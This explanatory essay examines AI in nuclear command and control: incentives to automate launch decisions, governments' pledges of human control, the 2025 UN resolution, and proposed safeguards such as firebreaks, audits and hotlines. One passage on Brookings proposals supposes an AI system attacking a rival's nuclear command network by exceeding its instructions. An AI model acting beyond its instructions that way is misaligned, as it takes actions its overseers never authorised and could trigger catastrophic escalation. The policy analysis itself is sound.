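Automation cannot deter an opponent who does not know about it. If the head of state switches on her system in secret, the rival seizes the island as before, and both sides lose 1,000. Announcing the system may not be enough. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that leaders are known to dislike giving up control and that no state is likely to share the source code of its launch system, because an enemy could search it for flaws. The Soviet Union never tried to explain its launch procedures to the United States, Podvig writes, and its 1982 no-first-use pledge met with considerable scepticism.

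An even simpler option, for a leader who can convince her opponent, is to bluff. In the island game, the rival only has to believe that there is a 1% chance of an automatic launch. A false announcement that achieves this saves the island with no risk of a mistaken launch, so it is better for her than a real system. But other governments may anticipate the bluff and demand stronger proof, such as a demonstration, which might require building the machine.

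### Whether competition could remove the human anyway

Two governments could both prefer human control and still each have an incentive to automate. Suppose a state that automates alone wins a dispute worth 10 from the other, while two automated states gain nothing from each other. Each automated system also has a 0.5% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, which amounts to an expected loss of 5 for each state. The table shows one state's result.

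| | Rival keeps human control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps human control | 0 | −15 |
| State automates | +5 | −10 |

The state gets a better result by automating, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both automate and end up at −10, though both would have preferred 0. This holds only while each government thinks its own system's risk of error is below 1%. At 2%, each would do better to keep human control, whatever the other did. Competition is therefore most dangerous when officials are confident in the technology, and the MPs in the survey did not see automated systems as significantly more prone to accidents. The result also assumes that the two threats can coexist. If one machine will fire unless an army withdraws, and the other will fire if anyone tries to make that army withdraw, neither side can avoid war by holding back.

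The Soviet case suggests that leaders can resist this pressure to automate even when they fear a powerful rival. Korobushin said that he and his colleagues were very afraid of an American first strike, yet by Surikov's account the Soviet Union did without the automatic trigger. This is only one case, and the record is incomplete.

Competition could more easily shorten the time a person has to decide. A government might put its forces on higher alert because its rival's missiles are faster, or buy warning software because its rival has done so. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use once there is reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft or missiles, so its leaders could decide on warning data alone. Podvig cautions that this provision may be meant mainly to keep attackers guessing. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear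 war*, argue that current AI can speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. A person would still give the launch order, but together these steps could leave a president with two minutes, one recommended option and no practical way to check it. Governments that trust their forces to survive an attack have less reason to accept such a deadline, even if their rivals move faster.

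## Promises to keep nuclear decisions in human hands

Most nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. The statements differ in how much of the decision they cover, and none gives other governments a way to check that it is being kept.

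### What each government has promised

The broadest wording dates from August 2022, when the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In it, they promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise also covers the warnings and assessments that reach a leader. The paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan points out, but two months earlier Britain had promised in its defence AI strategy to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons, whatever AI its strategic systems used.

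American officials asked China and Russia to make a similar promise. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," Paul Dean of the State Department said at a briefing that Fox News covered. In November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers the decision itself, but not the information that leaders base it on or how the order is carried out. A leader could arguably keep this promise while deciding on the advice of a single AI system and leaving machines to carry out the order. A leader could also arguably keep it by switching on an automatic retaliation system before a crisis and calling that the decision.

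In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". "Positive" implies that a launch requires someone to act, so a person who could only stop it would not be enough. The act therefore favours keeping people who could refuse an order in the launch process, although the provision gives them no right to refuse.

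The Trump administration retained the American promise but changed its wording. In 2022 the Biden administration pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration's May 2026 report to the NPT conference pledged a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. The change may be only stylistic, but the new version no longer refers to every critical action, so a government could claim that having one person somewhere in the process is enough.

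Russia told the same conference that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to an unofficial translation. In 2024 it had opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that people must bear ultimate responsibility and keep all relevant weapons systems under human control.

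| Statement | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Critical actions in informing and executing nuclear decisions | Political promise |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 | Execution of the president's decisions | Statement of policy in US law |
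| China, 2025 | All relevant weapons systems | National policy |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command systems that contain AI | Recommendation |
| United States, 2026 | Informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use | National policy |
| Russia, 2026 | Nuclear weapons in general | National policy |

Presidents Xi and Trump discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), China's account of the meeting includes the sentence "AI must be kept under human control", which does not mention nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed to hold further talks by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they will speed up work on military crisis communications. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI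 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that in mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution covering the whole nuclear command system. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep command systems containing AI under human control and stop those systems from initiating a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

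The United States, the United Kingdom and France opposed the resolution, although it was close to their own promises. The Assembly also asked states to explain how they would put human control into practice, and the resolution opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Either point could explain some of the opposition, so the vote is not evidence that these governments want machines to launch weapons.

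The resolution also seems to have lost support because it addressed nuclear command. In November, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, but approved a more general resolution on military AI by 166 to 5, with five abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

### Whether the promises bind anyone

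General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, and a government can withdraw a political promise by issuing a new statement. The US act is law, but Congress wrote the provision as a statement of policy about what AI "should not" do. A president who ignored it would probably face political trouble rather than a lawsuit.

Non-binding promises can also be dropped. The State Department's 2023 draft of a declaration on responsible military AI included a promise to keep humans involved in informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the Trump administration has not withdrawn the declaration but seems to give it little attention.

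Verifying these promises is harder still. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, includes the difficulty of verifying international agreements among five principles for using AI in this field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that states may have no way to confirm that humans control other states' weapons. Satellites can help count missile launchers, which is partly why Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, proposes a freeze on them. He puts the United States and Russia at fewer than 800 launchers each and China at about 550. But satellites can't show whether a person or a program sends the launch order. Even if inspectors examined the software, its owner could remove the human approval step in an update the next day.

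The promise to keep launch orders in human hands may still be believable, because leaders have their own reasons to keep it. AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than others to give up launch decisions, and notes that only the chairman of China's Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) similarly finds that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow launch by algorithm, though without formal commitments. But if leaders would have kept the decision anyway, the promise has changed little, except perhaps what their rivals expect.

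### What the promises leave out

AI is likely to be used mostly before anyone gives a launch order. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that ruling out a launch by machine does little to prevent unintended launches that result from AI's use earlier in the process. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly distinguishes the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi addressed, from the use of AI within nuclear command systems, which they did not. In the blockade scenario, a head of state who fires because software mislabelled some fuel trucks would still have kept Biden and Xi's promise.

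The American, British and French promise to keep humans involved in "informing" nuclear decisions should cover that mistake, but the three governments have not agreed on what it requires. The promise permits almost any use of AI before the launch order if an operator who reads an AI summary counts as human involvement. If a person has to check every item behind the summary, the partly automated warning systems already in use may violate the promise.

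Meanwhile, the US military is using more AI in the command responsible for its nuclear forces. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it subordinate to human authority. A year later his successor, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped analyse vast streams of data. That mission is wider than nuclear command, so Correll's statement does not mean that AI takes part in launch procedures. Scharre and Depp mention progress in using AI to protect the nuclear command systems themselves from cyberattack.

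The Pentagon plans a much larger role for AI in conventional war than in nuclear decisions. Its January 2026 AI strategy includes a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no minimum time or amount of information for that judgment.

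During the war with Iran, Admiral Cooper said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Like the promise Biden and Xi made, his statement is weak because it covers only the last step. People approved the strike that hit the school in Minab, so the arrangement he described was in place and did not protect the school.

A promise limited to nuclear systems could also fail to cover errors that come from conventional ones. Kimball writes that the Pentagon plans to connect its nuclear and conventional command systems more closely. A cyberattack on a shared network could then look like an attempt to disable a state's nuclear forces, even if the attacker only wanted to stop conventional air strikes.

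### The case for AI in warning systems

Barring AI from every step before the launch order could also be a mistake, because the current process is poor. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only a few minutes cannot weigh alternatives carefully. In that time, an AI tool might estimate the military effects and civilian harm of several options. The president might still choose worse than with a large staff and several hours, but neither is available during an attack.

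The Federation of American Scientists suggests that better warning might also give leaders more time. Scharre and Depp similarly argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that well-designed AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving detection and making retaliatory forces more resilient.

Whether a better filter reduces mistakes depends on how the crew responds to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning centre receives 100 false alarms in a decade and its crew mistakes 1% of them for real attacks, or one alarm. If AI removes 90 of the false alarms, the crew would have to become more than ten times as likely to misjudge each remaining one for the AI to make things worse. If software removes a share s of false alarms and the crew's error rate goes from e to e′, the number of mistakes falls as long as

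(1 − s) × e′ < e

A tenfold rise seems plausible because the ten remaining alarms would probably be the ones that most resembled real attacks, and the crew would have had less practice at dismissing alarms. The formula also does not account for real attacks that the software wrongly filters out. Missing an attack would do less harm to a state whose forces could survive it and retaliate later.

The argument for AI is strongest for checking sensors, where test data exist, and weaker for choosing nuclear targets. New Paradigms Forum sees a possible benefit there, while Kimball would keep AI out of target selection, both in war plans and after a nuclear war has begun. One compromise would let software estimate blast damage and casualties, which depend on physics and population data, but not predict how the enemy would respond.

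### Proposals to give the promise content

Scharre and Depp welcomed the 2024 agreement in their June 2026 reassessment as "a valuable first step", but said much work remained. In *Arms Control Today* in November 2026, the Arms Control Association called for agreements between states on operational safeguards. Kimball, the association's director, has suggested some. States would build "firebreaks" into their command systems to block any step towards nuclear use until a person approved it, and would keep early-warning software physically disconnected from launch authority.

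Physical separation would stop a faulty program from firing a missile by itself. It would not have helped in the blockade scenario, where the error reached the head of state in a briefing. Kimball's other proposals are more relevant to that problem. He wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to an international expert group about the AI they use in nuclear command. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he also proposes independent audits.

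*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Brookings Institution in September 2026, pairs American proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings with Chinese proposals by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. They were mainly concerned that an AI system could attack a rival's nuclear command network, through a malfunction or by exceeding its instructions, and leave the rival with minutes to decide whether the attack was deliberate. Promises about launch orders do not cover this danger. Sisson would allow only people to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such networks or on strategically important infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang would ban autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems and also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

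Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. This would partly answer Russia's objection to the term. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) suggests a more limited first step: nuclear-armed states would identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilising. They could agree, for example, that software which both raises an alarm and recommends a response is dangerous, without first defining human control.

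Jiang's final proposal is a military hotline on which one government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The hotline would help only if the other government answered, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says China's leadership may need days to agree on a response. A hotline would therefore work better if both governments decided in advance which officers could pass on a basic message, such as "we did not order this", without waiting for their leaders.

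Neither government has endorsed the Brookings proposals. Perry World House is more hopeful than most about such agreements. It argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly enough for a deal to stay relevant for years. Because so much AI is commercial, governments could also refer to testing standards that are already partly public, which would reveal less than describing a classified program.

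### Questions for an inspector or a legislator

Rival governments may never let each other examine their launch software, but a legislature can question its own government in secret. Asking whether there is a human in the loop would reveal little, because every government would say yes. The following questions would be harder to answer with a slogan:

- How many minutes does the leader have left after the staff finish their briefing, and is that long enough to ask a question and get an answer?
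- What evidence of an attack would remain if every AI system were switched off?
- Which statements in the briefing did AI help to produce, how confident were the original sources, and did any doubts disappear on the way?
- Who can stop the order, on what grounds, and what happened to the last person who did so in an exercise?

If new software saves the staff three minutes, timed records of exercises would show whether the leader gained that time or the staff had to finish three minutes sooner. An inspector could test whether evidence is independent by tracing each confirmation back to the sensor and the model that produced it.

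An inspector could easily check uncertainty by choosing 20 sentences from old briefings and asking the staff for the data behind each one. This check might have revealed how common reports like the one about the Chinese ship were.

The freedom to refuse is harder to measure because people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. A military could hide simulated attacks and false alarms in exercises that are safely separated from real forces. It should also track the careers of people who object in good faith, as Petrov did.

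A clean record in a few drills would be weak evidence that crews rarely make mistakes. If crews correctly dismissed all 20 simulated false alarms, their true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 drills without a mistake, and even those would not reproduce the fear of a real attack. Legislators should therefore ask how many drills the crews completed and how difficult the cases were, as well as how many they got right.

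Governments could share some of the answers with rivals, such as whether warning software is physically separate from launch systems. Other answers would help an attacker. For example, if a government published exactly who can stop a launch, an enemy would know whom to deceive, threaten or kill.
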